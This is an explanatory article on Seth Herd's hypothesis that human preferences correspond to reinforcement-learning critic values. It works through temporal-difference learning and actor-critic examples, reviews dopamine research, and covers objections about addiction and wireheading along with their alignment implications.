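# Seth Herd on human preferences as reinforcement-learning critic values, and what follows for AI alignment

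## What Herd claims, and how an actor and a critic learn

In *Human preferences as RL critic values* (2023), the cognitive neuroscientist Seth Herd proposed that what people call their values may be nearly the same thing as "values" in reinforcement learning (RL). In this branch of AI, a program learns by trial and error from a signal that measures how good an outcome was. A value is an estimate of future reward, and the part of the program that computes it is called the critic. Herd added that an AI governed by a critic may be easier to align (to give the goals that people intend) because its goals would be in one place.

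Herd published the post on 14 March 2023 on LessWrong, a discussion forum with many readers in AI safety. From 1999 to 2022 Herd worked in Randall O'Reilly's research group, first as a doctoral student and after 2006 as a researcher. The group builds neural network models of the brain, including models of vision, memory, attention and decision-making. On a profile page Herd recalls worrying since about 2004 that such research could speed up AI, and therefore growing reluctant to publish the full theories. Herd now works on alignment full-time as a research fellow at the Astera Institute, mostly on agents built from large language models.

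Herd meant the claim to cover everything that people would call a preference, as well as small subgoals that nobody would call a value, such as writing one function on the way to a finished program. On this view, a person's love of freedom and a programmer's wish to finish the function differ in how much value the critic assigns them, and in which contexts. Herd hedged the claim, writing that human preferences "might be largely the result of" a critic and calling the step from animal experiments to human values an extrapolation. He applied the idea to brain-like AGI, a hypothetical general AI that uses learning algorithms similar to those of the human brain. Herd thought that a powerful critic would make such a system more capable as well as easier to align, which would give developers a reason besides alignment to build a critic into it.

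Others had similar ideas at the time. Herd described the post as consistent with the theories of Steven Byrnes, a researcher on the safety of brain-like AGI, whose term "thought assessor" means roughly what Herd calls the critic. Herd also pointed to Kaj Sotala's *The Preference Fulfillment Hypothesis* (2023), which suggests that kindness requires only the ability to simulate other people and a reward attached to the thought of them getting what they want.

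### Reward, value and prediction error

In RL, "reward" and "value" are different quantities, though people use the words almost interchangeably in everyday speech. Many disputes about Herd's proposal come from confusing them with each other or with a third quantity, the reward prediction error.

Reward is the signal that marks an outcome as good or bad when it happens. In a game-playing program, the designer chooses the reward, such as 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. In an animal, it comes first from innate signals such as the taste of food. Value is a learned estimate of the total future reward to expect from a situation, with later rewards counting for less. A chess position can have a high value before anyone has won. A reward prediction error is the difference between the critic's earlier estimate and what the learner has since found out, either from a reward or from a change in expected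 future reward.

Lloyd and Dayan (2015), in *Tamping Ramping*, write the value of a state s, meaning the situation the learner is in, as

V(s) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

Here r₀ is the immediate reward, r₁ the reward one time step later, and so on. E is the average over everything that might happen from s onward. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much future rewards count. With γ = 0.9, a pellet of food one step away counts as much as 0.9 of a pellet now, and a pellet ten steps away as much as about 0.35.

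Everything after r₀ in that sum equals γ times the value of the next state, s'. Correct values therefore satisfy a consistency condition, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman:

V(s) = E[ r + γV(s') ]

A learner starts with wrong values and does not know the true averages. But on every step it can compare the two sides of the equation for the step it has just taken. The difference is the prediction error, δ:

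δ = r + γV(s') − V(s)

A positive δ means that things have turned out better than the estimate, a negative δ that they have turned out worse. The critic then corrects its estimate by a fraction of the error:

V(s) ← V(s) + αδ

The fraction α is the learning rate. Computer scientists call the method temporal-difference learning because it compares estimates from successive moments. Sutton and Barto (2018), in the standard textbook *Reinforcement Learning*, call their chapter on it the most important for the subject. The method is useful because the critic can improve each estimate using the next one, without waiting for the episode to end. The neuroscientists Lloyd and Dayan are interested in δ because brief bursts of dopamine in the brain resemble it.

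Herd describes the error as the derivative, or rate of change, of predicted reward. This holds when no reward arrives and γ is close to 1, because δ is then just the change in value from one moment to the next. So someone whose prospects have been excellent for a year is in a state of high value but has a prediction error of about zero.

### A light and a food pellet

Herd's example is a standard laboratory set-up in which an experimenter switches on a red light, waits three seconds, feeds a pellet to a hungry mouse, and repeats this many times. To calculate the values, we can give the pellet a reward of 1, set α = 0.5 and γ = 1, and treat the whole time from light to pellet as one state. Each trial ends with the pellet. The light comes on at unpredictable moments, so nothing beforehand signals that food is near, and the value of the time before the light stays at 0.

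On the first trial, the light means nothing to the mouse, so its value is 0 and the error when it comes on is 0. When the pellet arrives, the error is 1 − 0 = 1, and the critic raises the value of the light by half of that, to 0.5. On the second trial, the light moves the mouse from a state worth 0 to a state worth 0.5, which gives an error of 0.5. The pellet is now half expected, so its error is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, and the critic raises the value of the light by half of that, to 0.75.

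| Trial | Error at the light | Error at the pellet | Value of the light afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.875 |
| 4 | 0.875 | 0.125 | 0.9375 |

The two errors add up to 1 on every trial. Learning moves the error from the pellet to the light, and by the tenth trial almost all of it has moved. Reward, value and prediction error are then clearly distinct, since the pellet still delivers a reward of 1, the light has a value of nearly 1, and the prediction error at the pellet is nearly 0. If the experimenter now withholds the pellet, the error at the time it was due is about −1, and the value of the light drops by half.

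Value spreads backward from the reward one state at a time, so an event long before a reward can acquire value. Suppose the critic divides the three seconds into an early part and a late part, instead of treating them as one state. The first pellet raises only the value of the late part, to 0.5. On the second trial, the passage from early to late produces an error of 0.5, which raises the value of the early part to 0.25. The onset of the light first produces an error on the third trial. If a click always came before the light, the error would eventually move to the click.

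Herd also mentions experiments in which the pellet follows the light only half the time. The value of the light then settles near 0.5. Switching on the light gives an error of +0.5, a delivered pellet gives 1 − 0.5 = +0.5, and a missing pellet gives 0 − 0.5 = −0.5. The last two occur equally often and cancel, so the estimate doesn't drift on average. With a learning rate α as high as 0.5, it would still jump after every trial, while a rate of 0.05 would keep it close to 0.5. The errors at the time of the pellet continue however long the training lasts, because the mouse can't predict whether the pellet will come.

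### How the critic trains the actor

The mouse in these examples only waits. A learner that can also act needs a rule for choosing actions, which RL researchers call a policy. The part of the system that holds the policy is the actor. Lloyd and Dayan explain the names this way: the actor selects actions, and the critic criticizes them using δ, the same number that corrects the critic's own estimates.

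In a simple actor, every action a that is possible in state s has a strength, H(s, a), and stronger actions are more likely. After each action the actor adjusts the strength of what it has just done, at a learning rate β:

H(s, a) ← H(s, a) + βδ

Suppose a mouse faces two levers. The left one always delivers a pellet and the right one never does. At first the mouse presses each half the time, so the value of standing in front of the levers is about 0.5. A left press then gives an error of +0.5, which makes left presses more likely. A right press gives an error of −0.5, which makes right presses less likely. As the mouse shifts to the left lever, this value climbs toward 1 and the error from a left press shrinks toward 0. Learning stops once the pellet is no longer a surprise, although the mouse keeps pressing the lever and eating.

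The value changed in this example while the levers stayed the same. Values depend on the policy because they estimate how much reward will follow if the learner keeps behaving as it does now. A chess position that is worth a lot to a grandmaster may be worth little to a beginner, who will waste the advantage. Actor and critic therefore have to learn together. The critic evaluates the current policy, the actor improves on it, and the critic then has to update its estimates to match the improved policy.

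The critic is most useful when rewards are rare. If a lever produces no food and only switches on the red light, and the light has already reached a value of 0.875 through the trials above, pressing the lever takes the mouse from a state worth 0 to a state worth 0.875. The error is +0.875, so lever-pressing grows stronger before any pellet arrives. Without a critic, the learner would have to wait for the pellet and then spread the credit over everything it had done in the meantime, which is a very slow way to find the good moves in a long game with a single reward at the end. Herd counts bridging the gap to rare rewards among the main advantages of a powerful critic.

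### Scoring the future

So far the critic has only trained the actor. An engineer could remove it after training, and the actor would behave as before. Researchers call this behavior model-free because the learner acts from trained habit, without predicting what its actions will lead to. In model-based choice, the learner predicts the outcomes of its options and compares their values. The critic supplies those values, so it directly affects the decision.

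AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, does this before every move. There are far too many lines of play to follow them all to the end of the game, so it follows promising ones for some distance and has its critic estimate how likely the resulting positions are to lead to a win. The program uses these estimates to judge the first move of each line, and plays one that comes out well. Its training differs in detail from the mouse's. AlphaZero's critic learns from the final results of games, and its actor learns to imitate the moves that the search favored. Moves found by looking ahead thus become habits, which direct the next search to better lines.

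A change in the critic affects the two uses at different speeds. If the estimated value of some outcome falls from 0.7 to 0.2, a system that looks ahead can steer away from that outcome at its next decision, but a trained habit persists until enough new errors have weakened it. Herd's idea that a critic could govern a whole system depends on the critic both training habits over time and scoring plans as they come up.

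Herd thinks people plan much as AlphaZero plays. Someone weighing a job offer imagines a few steps ahead and has a sense of how good that situation is, without tracing the offer's consequences all the way to future meals and warm rooms. In Herd's account, that sense is the output of a critic.

### The critic head

The mouse examples store one number for each state, which works for a light and two levers. Chess has far more positions than any computer could list, so modern programs compute values with a neural network. The actor and critic usually share most of this network. The shared part, called the body, turns the raw input, such as a board or a screen, into an internal description. Two small output parts, called heads, take this description as input. The actor head gives a probability for each possible action, and the critic head gives a single number, the value. Herd named AlphaZero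 and OpenAI Five, a system that plays the video game Dota 2, as programs built this way.

In its simplest form a critic head is a weighted sum. If h₁, h₂ and so on measure how active each feature of the internal description is, then

V = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + …

and learning changes each weight in proportion to the error and to the activity of its feature: wᵢ ← wᵢ + αδhᵢ. Imagine that the red light activates one feature for "red" and another for "lamp on", each at a strength of 1. If both weights start at 0, training with the pellet ends with a weight of 0.5 on each, which gives the red light its value of 1. A green lamp that the mouse has never seen activates only "lamp on", and it starts out with a value of 0.5. The critic has generalized, for better or worse, from one lamp to another.

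Sharing a body takes little extra computation and gives the critic access to everything the system has learned to represent. Herd stresses that this can include features learned without any reward, for instance by predicting what comes next, which is how the language model behind ChatGPT acquired most of its knowledge. A critic attached to such a body could assign value to any concept the body represents. Herd hypothesizes that the human critic uses better and more abstract concepts than the RL systems of 2023 had. How much a system with a shared body values a concept would depend on the weights that lead from the concept to the critic, and Herd proposes to edit these weights.

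## The brain evidence, and the step from food pellets to abstract values

The critic Herd describes would have to estimate value from anything the rest of the brain can represent. Recordings from animals give good evidence that the brain has a critic for simple rewards such as food and water, but the evidence that the same system evaluates abstract ideas is much weaker.

### Where the actor and the critic are

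The prediction error δ probably corresponds to the activity of dopamine neurons in the midbrain. These neurons lie in two neighboring areas, the ventral tegmental area and the substantia nigra, and send their fibers mainly to the striatum, the input area of the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain. Wolfram Schultz and colleagues first found in monkeys that some of these neurons briefly fire faster after an unexpected reward. Researchers often had to judge from the electrical signal alone whether a cell released dopamine. The review *Striatal Dopamine Signals and Reward Learning* (2023) explains that Naoshige Uchida's laboratory strengthened the case by using a light-sensitive channel to identify dopamine neurons during recording.

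Herd treats the basal ganglia as the actor. Loops of fibers run from every area of the frontal cortex through the basal ganglia and back. *How Sequential Interactive Processing Within Frontostriatal Loops Supports a Continuum of Habitual...* (O'Reilly, Nair and colleagues, 2020), which Herd co-wrote, describes these loops as accepting or rejecting actions that the cortex has proposed. A "Go" pathway favors the action and a "NoGo" pathway opposes it. Bursts of dopamine strengthen the Go pathway and dips strengthen the NoGo pathway, much as δ raises or lowers the strength of an action in a simple actor.

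In the same paper, the critic consists of the amygdala (best known for its role in fear), the ventral (lower) part of the striatum, and related areas. Steven Byrnes instead counts the basal ganglia as part of the thought assessor. Herd calls the difference terminological, which seems fair because his own group places the ventral striatum, a part of the basal ganglia, in the critic.

A learner can learn from reward without a critic by storing a value for each action instead of each situation, and correcting it with an error in that action's value. Colas, Pauli and colleagues (2017), in *Distinct prediction errors in mesostriatal circuits of the human brain mediate learning*, designed a task to tell these action-value errors apart from errors in the value of a situation. They scanned 39 people who were learning which pictures led to money. On half the trials the participants chose between two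 arrows, and on the other half the computer moved them along without a choice. The passive trials helped separate the value of a situation from the value of an action, which usually rise and fall together.

After excluding four people whose choices were insensitive to the outcomes, Colas and colleagues found the kind of error a critic produces in the substantia nigra and in both the ventral and the dorsal (upper) striatum. But they also found errors in action values throughout the striatum. Of the 22 models they compared with people's choices, the best combined an actor, a critic and a learner of action values. So the study supports a critic, but alongside another system that also drives learning.

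Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures changes in blood oxygen that follow neural activity, but it cannot show which chemical the active cells released. So a signal in the striatum that behaves like a prediction error may come from dopamine, from cortical input, or from local cells. Even with fMRI measurements every 1.5 millimeters, Colas and colleagues could not precisely outline the part of the substantia nigra that contains the dopamine neurons.

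### Two circuits for one error

In temporal-difference learning, one equation produces every prediction error. *A Systems-Neuroscience Model of Phasic Dopamine* (Mollick, Hazy and colleagues, 2020), which Herd co-wrote, argues that the brain needs two systems to produce them.

When the mouse first gets a pellet after the red light, the pellet is unexpected and the dopamine neurons burst. The pellet also excites cells in the amygdala that represent this kind of food, and the burst helps strengthen the connections from the light to those cells. After some trials, the light excites them by itself. Another part of the amygdala compares the evidence that food is coming with the evidence that it isn't, and the dopamine neurons burst when the balance shifts toward food. Because only the shift triggers a burst, there isn't another one if the amygdala stays active while the light stays on.

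A second system cancels the dopamine burst that the pellet would otherwise cause. The amygdala triggers an expectation in the orbitofrontal cortex, an area behind the forehead that, in this account, keeps track of which reward is due and when. The expectation activates cells in the ventral striatum, which inhibit the dopamine neurons around the time the pellet arrives. The same cells excite the lateral habenula, a small structure that can silence dopamine neurons. The pellet's arrival offsets this excitation. If no pellet comes, the habenula makes the dopamine neurons pause, and this pause is the negative error.

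Having two systems explains why, in recordings from animals, the two errors don't always add up to 1 the way they did with the light and the pellet. For much of the training, bursts occur at both the cue and the reward. When the reward comes more than about four seconds after the cue, the burst at the reward hardly shrinks, however long the training lasts. The model also has separate cells for learning that a reward no longer follows a cue. Animals that have stopped responding to a cue relearn the response faster than they first learned it, which makes sense if the old association survived.

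Mollick and colleagues ran 12 simulations of conditioning experiments, including ones on relearning, cues that gain value by preceding other cues, and cues that signal safety from punishment. The model reproduced the main patterns in the animal data, which shows that the proposed circuit could produce them. This is weaker evidence that the brain works this way, because the researchers built the model with many of these findings in mind. They also propose tests. For example, switching off particular cells in the ventral striatum after training should bring back the dopamine burst at an expected reward.

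### Choosing one plan at a time

Herd helped to develop a larger model for deliberate decisions. *Neural Mechanisms of Human Decision-Making* (Herd, Krueger and colleagues, 2019 preprint, published in a journal in 2021) divides a decision among four components. One part of the cortex, the Proposer, selects a single candidate plan. Another, the Predictor, can then predict the plan's outcome and how rewarding it would be, though the brain may skip this step to save time. The Actor, in the basal ganglia, accepts or rejects the plan, and after a rejection the Proposer generates another. Once the person has acted, the Critic compares the outcome with its expectation, and the resulting dopamine signal trains the Actor and the Proposer.

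The researchers tested a small network of 975 units on an abstract task with ten situations, four goals and five possible plans. The network had to find a plan that would achieve the current goal. They withheld 4 of the 40 situation-goal pairs during training. The trained network chose a good plan on 93% of trials with familiar pairs and 63% with new ones, compared with roughly 32% by chance. When plans were proposed at random instead of by the trained Proposer, the score on new pairs rose to 94%. The full network had adapted to good first proposals and tended to accept the first plan even when it was only a guess.

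The Critic was essential. The main task contained no punishments, so a failed plan produced a negative signal only because the Critic had predicted a reward. Without the Critic, the network learned only from its successes and ended up accepting every plan.

Another result complicates Herd's later claim. A version of the network that predicted only how valuable a plan would be, without predicting its concrete outcome, scored 88% on familiar pairs but no better than chance on new ones. Value estimates were useful in new situations only when the network could also predict what a plan would lead to. The value that decides whether the network accepts a plan comes from the Predictor, in the cortex, while the Critic operates after the action. In the 2023 post, however, the critic also scores plans. One can count the cortical estimates as part of the critic, but the critic would then span several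 brain areas and be less of a single component than the post implies.

### Information, juice and reputation

Herd cites two experiments as signs that the dopamine system deals with more than food and drink. *Midbrain dopamine neurons signal preference for advance information about upcoming rewards* (Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka, 2009) describes the first, in which two monkeys chose between colored targets on a screen. One target produced a symbol that revealed the size of an upcoming drink of water, and the other a meaningless symbol. A few seconds after choosing, the monkey received a large or a small drink, with equal odds whichever target it had chosen. One monkey chose the informative target about 80% of the time and the other nearly always.

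The researchers ran a second task to check whether the monkeys wanted the information because it let them prepare their mouths and enjoy the water more. Every trial in this task revealed the size of the drink well in advance, and the monkeys' choice affected only how early they learned it. They still preferred to know sooner.

The researchers also recorded from 47 presumed dopamine neurons during the first task. Neurons that burst at the sign of a large drink generally also responded more to the target that signaled information. This difference was larger in the monkey with the stronger preference. In the other monkey, it tended to be larger in sessions where the animal chose information more often (a correlation of 0.44).

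This is the post's best evidence that dopamine neurons respond to something an animal can't eat or drink. But the information was still about water, and Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka could not determine why it had value. The symbol for a large drink may have attracted the monkeys more than the symbol for a small one put them off. *The modulation of savouring by prediction error and its effects on choice* (2016) models similar behavior as a result of the pleasure of looking forward to a reward.

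Two other experiments with monkeys support Herd's case. Mollick and colleagues describe one in which only one of two cues led to a reward, and the cues swapped roles from one block of trials to the next. After a single trial had revealed a swap, the dopamine neurons responded to the other cue according to its new value, even though the monkey had not yet seen that cue in the new block. So the critic must have had access to the monkey's knowledge of the task, beyond a record of which cue had preceded a reward.

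In *Dopamine neurons encode trial-by-trial subjective reward value in an auction-like task*, Hill, Hickman and colleagues (2024) trained monkeys over several years to bid for juice under rules that reward accurate bids. The monkeys' bids for the same amount of juice varied from trial to trial, and their dopamine responses varied with the bids. The responses therefore tracked how much the monkey wanted the juice at that moment, as we would expect if preferences and critic values are closely related.

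The second experiment in Herd's post, *Processing of social and monetary rewards in the human striatum* (2008), by Keise Izuma and colleagues, scanned the brains of 19 people on two days. On the first day, the participants picked cards for small sums of money, then answered personality questionnaires and introduced themselves on video. On the second, they saw judgments of themselves, supposedly from strangers, that the researchers had chosen in advance. Money and praise activated overlapping parts of the striatum. The same neurons may have responded to both rewards, or separate groups of neurons close together may have responded to each.

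Wake and Izuma, in *A common neural code for social and monetary rewards in the human striatum* (2017), reanalyzed the scans to find out which. In the left caudate nucleus, a part of the striatum, the fine patterns of activity for large sums of money and for high praise were weakly correlated, at 0.069 on average. A program trained to distinguish high monetary reward from none also distinguished high praise from none 59.9% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. A program trained on praise scored 55.3% on money. In the left putamen, another part of the striatum that had responded to both rewards, the patterns showed no significant correlation.

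These effects are statistically significant but small. Herd writes that the blood-oxygen activity "matches release of dopamine", but the study did not measure dopamine. *Social and monetary reward learning engage overlapping neural substrates* reports a study in which people learned to obtain money or pictures of smiling faces. For both rewards, activity in the striatum followed prediction errors, while activity in an area of the frontal cortex followed the value of the options at the time of choice.

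### Freedom and subgoals

Herd extrapolates from these findings to abstract concepts. In the strongest version of the hypothesis, when someone says they value freedom, their concept of freedom triggers a release of dopamine.

Herd admits that no direct data show how the critic works in complex and abstract domains. Researchers have no recordings from animals thinking about abstract ideas, and they place electrodes in human brains only when a patient needs them for treatment. Herd and colleagues wrote that nobody knew whether the dopamine system takes part even in the simpler case of learning from other people's misfortunes.

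The freedom example also doesn't distinguish value from a change in value. Someone who has been free for decades may value freedom highly without getting a burst of dopamine from the thought of it, but a prisoner who learns that their sentence will end early should get a large one. In the model by Mollick and colleagues, sustained activity in the amygdala corresponds more closely to value, and a dopamine burst marks a rise in value. Herd's hypothesis is compatible with this distinction, but the distinction affects how to test it. An experimenter who looked for dopamine bursts whenever people thought about what they cherish might find few, even if Herd were right.

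Subgoals would acquire value in the same way. A programmer who has often succeeded by breaking problems into pieces would come to value doing so. O'Reilly and colleagues describe similar steps in chess, such as deciding to threaten a valuable piece instead of defending a knight. In their theory, the brain selects such a plan and holds it in mind using circuits much like those that select movements. They propose that splitting a problem into steps, and accepting or rejecting each one, makes human thinking so much more powerful than that of other animals.

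Herd therefore thinks that a strong critic aids intelligence by picking out promising subgoals, as well as by bridging the gap to rare rewards. Most of the subgoals a person could pursue would lead nowhere.

The neuroscientist Read Montague had made a related argument in his popular book *Why Choose This Book?* (2006). By Herd's account, Montague holds that people can make essentially anything a source of reward, and calls this a human superpower. Herd takes this to mean that humans owe their intelligence to a more powerful critic than other mammals have. In presenting their decision model, however, Herd and colleagues argued that the circuits known from animals are enough to explain complex human decisions, if people use them one step at a time and supply them with the more abstract concepts of the human cortex. In that case, much of the human advantage would lie in the concepts and the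 sequence of steps, and the critic itself could be fairly ordinary.

### Punishment, flavor and scale

Dopamine neurons don't all seem to carry the same prediction error. If they did, all of them should pause at an unexpected punishment, but Matsumoto and Hikosaka (2009), in *Two types of dopamine neuron distinctly convey positive and negative motivational signals*, found that only a subset did so in monkeys given drinks and puffs of air to the face. Bromberg-Martin, Matsumoto and Hikosaka (2010), in *Dopamine in motivational control*, review evidence that dopamine neurons also respond to events that are merely alerting. Schultz (2010), in *Dopamine signals for reward value and risk*, instead emphasizes that relatively few dopamine neurons become active after punishers.

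Herd suggests that dopamine released during bad events may direct attention to their causes, so that the animal can plan to avoid them, and holds that such findings do not fundamentally change the account. Mollick and colleagues also think that most dopamine neurons pause at punishments, while smaller groups with different connections burst. Their model includes the bursting cells as a second type but does not use their output. The ordinary cells also pose a problem, because even after extensive training they keep pausing at a puff of air that the animal fully expects, when δ should have shrunk to zero.

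Flavor raises a different difficulty. Suppose an animal expects chocolate milk and gets vanilla milk that it likes equally well. The total reward is the same, so δ is zero and the animal should learn nothing. In experiments of this kind, animals do learn about a new cue that accompanies the switch, and the learning depends on dopamine neurons. Other studies in rats and people suggest that brief dopamine signals carry information beyond value. Mollick and colleagues explain the effect with a model in which the amygdala and the ventral striatum represent each kind of reward separately, and these representations are combined only at the dopamine neurons. Such a critic contains much more than the single number that AlphaZero's critic head produces.

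Dopamine responses also adapt to the rewards on offer. Tobler, Fiorillo and Schultz (2005), in *Adaptive Coding of Reward Value by Dopamine Neurons*, found that the responses shift with the average reward a cue predicts and change in sensitivity with how widely the rewards vary. Schultz describes the response as scaled in units of standard deviation, a common measure of spread. If one cue means 0 or 4 pellets with equal odds, and another means 0 or 10, the average rewards are 2 and 5, and so are the standard deviations. Getting the larger amount produces an error of 2 after the first cue and 5 after the second. Divided by the standard deviation, both errors equal 1, so the dopamine response would be the same for four pellets as for ten.

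In Herd's rougher version of the effect, four pellets evoke a large response in an animal that has never received more than four in the experiment, but only about 4/10 of that response if it has recently received ten. He concludes that people do not maximize any single quantity, because how much an outcome counts depends on what they experienced before. The recordings show only that dopamine does not measure reward on a fixed scale. Whether this rescaling also distorts people's choices depends on whether other brain areas track the scale and correct for it, and Mollick and colleagues list the rescaling among the open questions. If it does distort choices, two people with the same innate rewards could end up with different values only because they met better and worse outcomes in a different order.

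## Whether preferences lie in the critic, in trained habits or in fixed drives

If Herd is right, anyone who could read a person's critic would know what that person wants. Commenters on his post and several other theorists instead place preferences in the actor's habits, in drives fixed by evolution, or in concepts people absorb from their culture.

### The heroin objection

One commenter on *Human preferences as RL critic values* pointed out that heroin would excite their reward system, yet it would be wrong to say that they prefer heroin. They avoid it because of habits learned over a lifetime, which contradict how the critic would respond if they tried the drug. The commenter concluded that the preference lies in the actor. Someone who studied only the brain's reward circuitry would lack the information needed to learn the person's values.

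Herd agreed that the actor controls much of what people do. But he replied that the critic trained the actor, so the critic's values still govern behavior except where the training generalizes badly. The critic also influences choices directly when people predict the outcomes of their options. Herd thought he avoided heroin because he foresaw the life of an addict and gave it a very low value.

Suppose, for illustration, that a person's critic assigns +10 to the high from heroin, −50 to a life of addiction, and 0 to staying away from the drug. If both the high and the addiction come to mind, heroin scores −40 and the person refuses it. If only the high comes to mind, heroin scores +10 and the person takes it, even though the critic's estimates haven't changed. If the person thinks of addiction but gives it a probability p, heroin scores 10 − 50p, so they take it whenever p is below 0.2.

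So the choice depends on what the person predicts as well as on the critic. Herd accepted this, describing the decision as an interaction between the actor, the critic and a world model (the part that predicts what would happen). He thought the actor probably governs whether a person makes the prediction at all. This concession matters because nobody could then read the person's preference from the critic alone.

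Much of the remaining disagreement comes from confusing innate reward with learned value. Heroin produces a strong reward signal in people who take it, but someone who has never taken it hasn't had the prediction error that would raise their critic's estimate of its value. Their critic has learned about heroin only indirectly, for instance from stories about addicts, and its estimate may well be negative.

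Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, makes a related argument in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). Turner describes an algorithm that keeps a table of how valuable each situation is and repeatedly passes those values back to neighboring situations. If an extremely rewarding drug existed on the other side of the world, its value would spread back through the table until the agent set off to get it. Real learners never explore every option, so their learning doesn't force them to become addicts. Turner concludes that trained agents will not in general make reward itself their main aim. The argument also supports Herd, since a critic that has never encountered the drug has had no training that would lead it to value the drug highly.

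In September 2023 Turner added a note that the post is about model-free methods. Herd has since argued that people who plan do pursue future reward, but badly, because they imagine a few striking outcomes and roughly average the rewards they expect from them.

The commenter gave another reason for separating the critic from a person's values. Evolution could not build a critic that already understood the world, so it supplied early rewards that lead a child toward useful experiences. An adult need not value those rewards. Herd agreed, and answered that adult values appear in the critic only after a great deal of learning, during which the critic connects a small set of innate rewards to other things.

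### Three kinds of steering

In September 2023 Herd distinguished three ways a mind can steer its behavior. In the simplest, the critic only trains habits. For example, Herd might open the fridge as he passes it, even when he isn't hungry. With enough experience he would stop doing this when full, because the habit can come to depend on signals from the body. Herd hesitated to call this steering at all.

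The next kind is model-based choice, in which the critic scores predicted outcomes. In the most deliberate kind, a person chooses an explicit goal, such as starting a business, and works backward to the steps that would achieve it. Herd distinguishes such goals from values.

The commenter is right about the first kind. When someone has refused drugs for so long that they walk past a dealer without a thought, their preference is in the actor, because they are not consulting any estimate. Herd's account is more convincing when someone stops to consider an offer. A resolution to stay clean belongs to the third kind, and can keep a person thinking about the consequences of addiction when a craving would otherwise push those thoughts aside.

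Addiction poses a different problem for Herd. Holton and Berridge (2014), in *Addiction between compulsion and choice*, explain that addicts can relapse long after withdrawal has ended, still intensely wanting a drug they see as damaging and worthless in every respect. If a high critic value explains the wanting, the addict "values" the drug in the RL sense while sincerely denying that it has any value.

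Steven Byrnes avoids this difficulty in *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* by theorizing about desires. He counts anything that leads an agent to do one thing instead of another as a desire, including the urge for another cigarette. He expects desires to conflict, because a plan can seem attractive when a person thinks of it one way and unattractive when they think of it another way. Herd's hypothesis explains desires in this broad sense better than it explains what people call their values, which they usually endorse.

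A hypothetical pill that reliably prevents addiction and every other harm could help settle the heroin question. Suppose a person who avoids heroin takes the pill and believes it works. In the example above, this removes the −50 and leaves +10. If they now want heroin, their refusal depended on predicted outcomes. If they still refuse, the critic might have attached a negative value to heroin itself, so an experimenter would also have to measure the critic's estimate. If they kept refusing after that estimate had turned positive, this would show that the preference was in the actor.

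### Rewarding oneself by imagining

If just thinking about freedom produces a burst of dopamine, people could reward themselves all day by doing so. This would be a form of wireheading, because they would get the reward signal without the outcome it is meant to track. Herd raised the problem in his post, and another commenter pressed it, doubting that a critic able to value any concept was viable because any flaw would quickly grow out of control.

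The commenter preferred the psychologist Michael Tomasello's idea that social and sharing motives are a fixed basis for most human behavior. Humans and chimpanzees differ strongly in these motives, which makes it plausible that they are innate. The commenter added that even this basis could fail. People who reward one another with approval can end up in a cult, which lasts until it conflicts with survival.

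Herd's first answer is that a critic can learn when a promising thought will lead to nothing. In his example, a red light predicts food except when a blue light comes on with it. Herd calls the blue light a "blocker", but psychologists call this effect conditioned inhibition. Blocking is a different effect. As Schultz explains, an animal that already fully expects a reward does not learn to treat an added cue as a predictor of it.

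The weighted sum in a simple critic head shows how conditioned inhibition could apply to daydreams. Let one feature represent freedom, with weight w_F, and another represent "only imagining", with weight w_I. Real freedom activates only the first feature and brings a reward of 1. A daydream activates both and brings nothing. The estimates are correct when

w_F = 1 and w_F + w_I = 0, so w_I = −1.

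Suppose the critic starts with w_F = 1 and w_I = 0, and has a learning rate of 0.5. The first daydream produces an error of −1, which lowers both weights by 0.5. The critic now values the daydream at 0, but the concept of freedom has also lost half its value. An experience of real freedom then raises w_F to 0.75. If the two kinds of experience keep alternating, the weights approach 1 and −1.

Dopamine neurons behave as this requires. Schultz reports that their firing does not dip when no reward follows a conditioned inhibitor, and that they fire a strong burst when a reward does follow. The inhibition comes from actual omissions of an expected reward. *The Role of the Lateral Habenula in Inhibitory Learning from Reward Omission* describes how dips in dopamine spread from the missing reward to the cues that predict its absence.

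But this learning takes time, and at first it can have the opposite effect. Muñiz-Diez, Muñiz-Moreno and Loy (2021), in *Second-Order Conditioning and Conditioned Inhibition in Different Moments of the Same Training*, trained rats with a cue that was followed by food when it appeared alone but not when a second cue accompanied it. Early in training, especially when food trials greatly outnumbered the others, the second cue tended to become attractive. It was most likely to become an inhibitor late in training, after many trials without food. *Do rats learn conditional independence?* describes an experiment by Yin and colleagues in which a cue changed from attractive to inhibitory as training continued.

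Something similar happens in people. In *Second-Order Conditioning and Conditioned Inhibition*, participants put under time pressure treated the added cue as a cause of the outcome, while those with time to be accurate tended to learn that the cue prevented it. Several individual effects were not statistically significant, however. If daydreams follow the same pattern, a new one would first gain appeal and lose it only after repeated disappointment.

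Another weakness of the simple sum is that it subtracts the same amount from every imagined thing, so a concept worth 3 would still be worth 2 in a daydream. Herd deals with this better in his second answer, where he suggests that imagined things produce weaker signals than real ones. If imagination activated every feature at a tenth of its normal strength, the same concept would be worth only 0.3. The ranking of imagined outcomes would stay the same, which matters because planning depends on comparing them.

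Herd's third answer is that reality eventually corrects the critic. Someone who daydreams about fresh meat all afternoon will be very hungry by evening. A person who argues about freedom on the internet for months may lose their job and then place less value on the theories they defended, or on arguing. This is plausible, but the correction would be slow and imprecise. In a conditioning experiment, the food is due within seconds. Freedom has no due time in a daydream, so it is unclear when the negative prediction error should occur. Evening hunger also follows a whole day of thoughts, and the critic would have to devalue the right ones.

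In the third answer, Herd accepted the commenter's central point that the critic needs grounding in real rewards, but they still disagreed about which rewards are innate. Herd thought an innate reward for social approval probably exists, though he had looked for hard evidence and found none. Approval might instead gain its value because it often comes with food, water and shelter. He thought this difference didn't matter for the range of things a critic can learn to value.

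Herd's three answers cover daydreams better than drugs or electrodes, because a drug can produce the reward signal itself, so the expected reward still arrives. Blocking in the strict sense may help here. A child learns that candy predicts a certain reward, and later learns that certain brain signals predict it too. Byrnes argues that by then the reward is no longer a surprise, so no prediction error remains to make the brain signals desirable in themselves. Turner adds that someone who cares about dogs can foresee that wireheading would turn them into a person who doesn't. These arguments explain why people might never start, but they are less useful for explaining why someone who has already tried the drug would stop.

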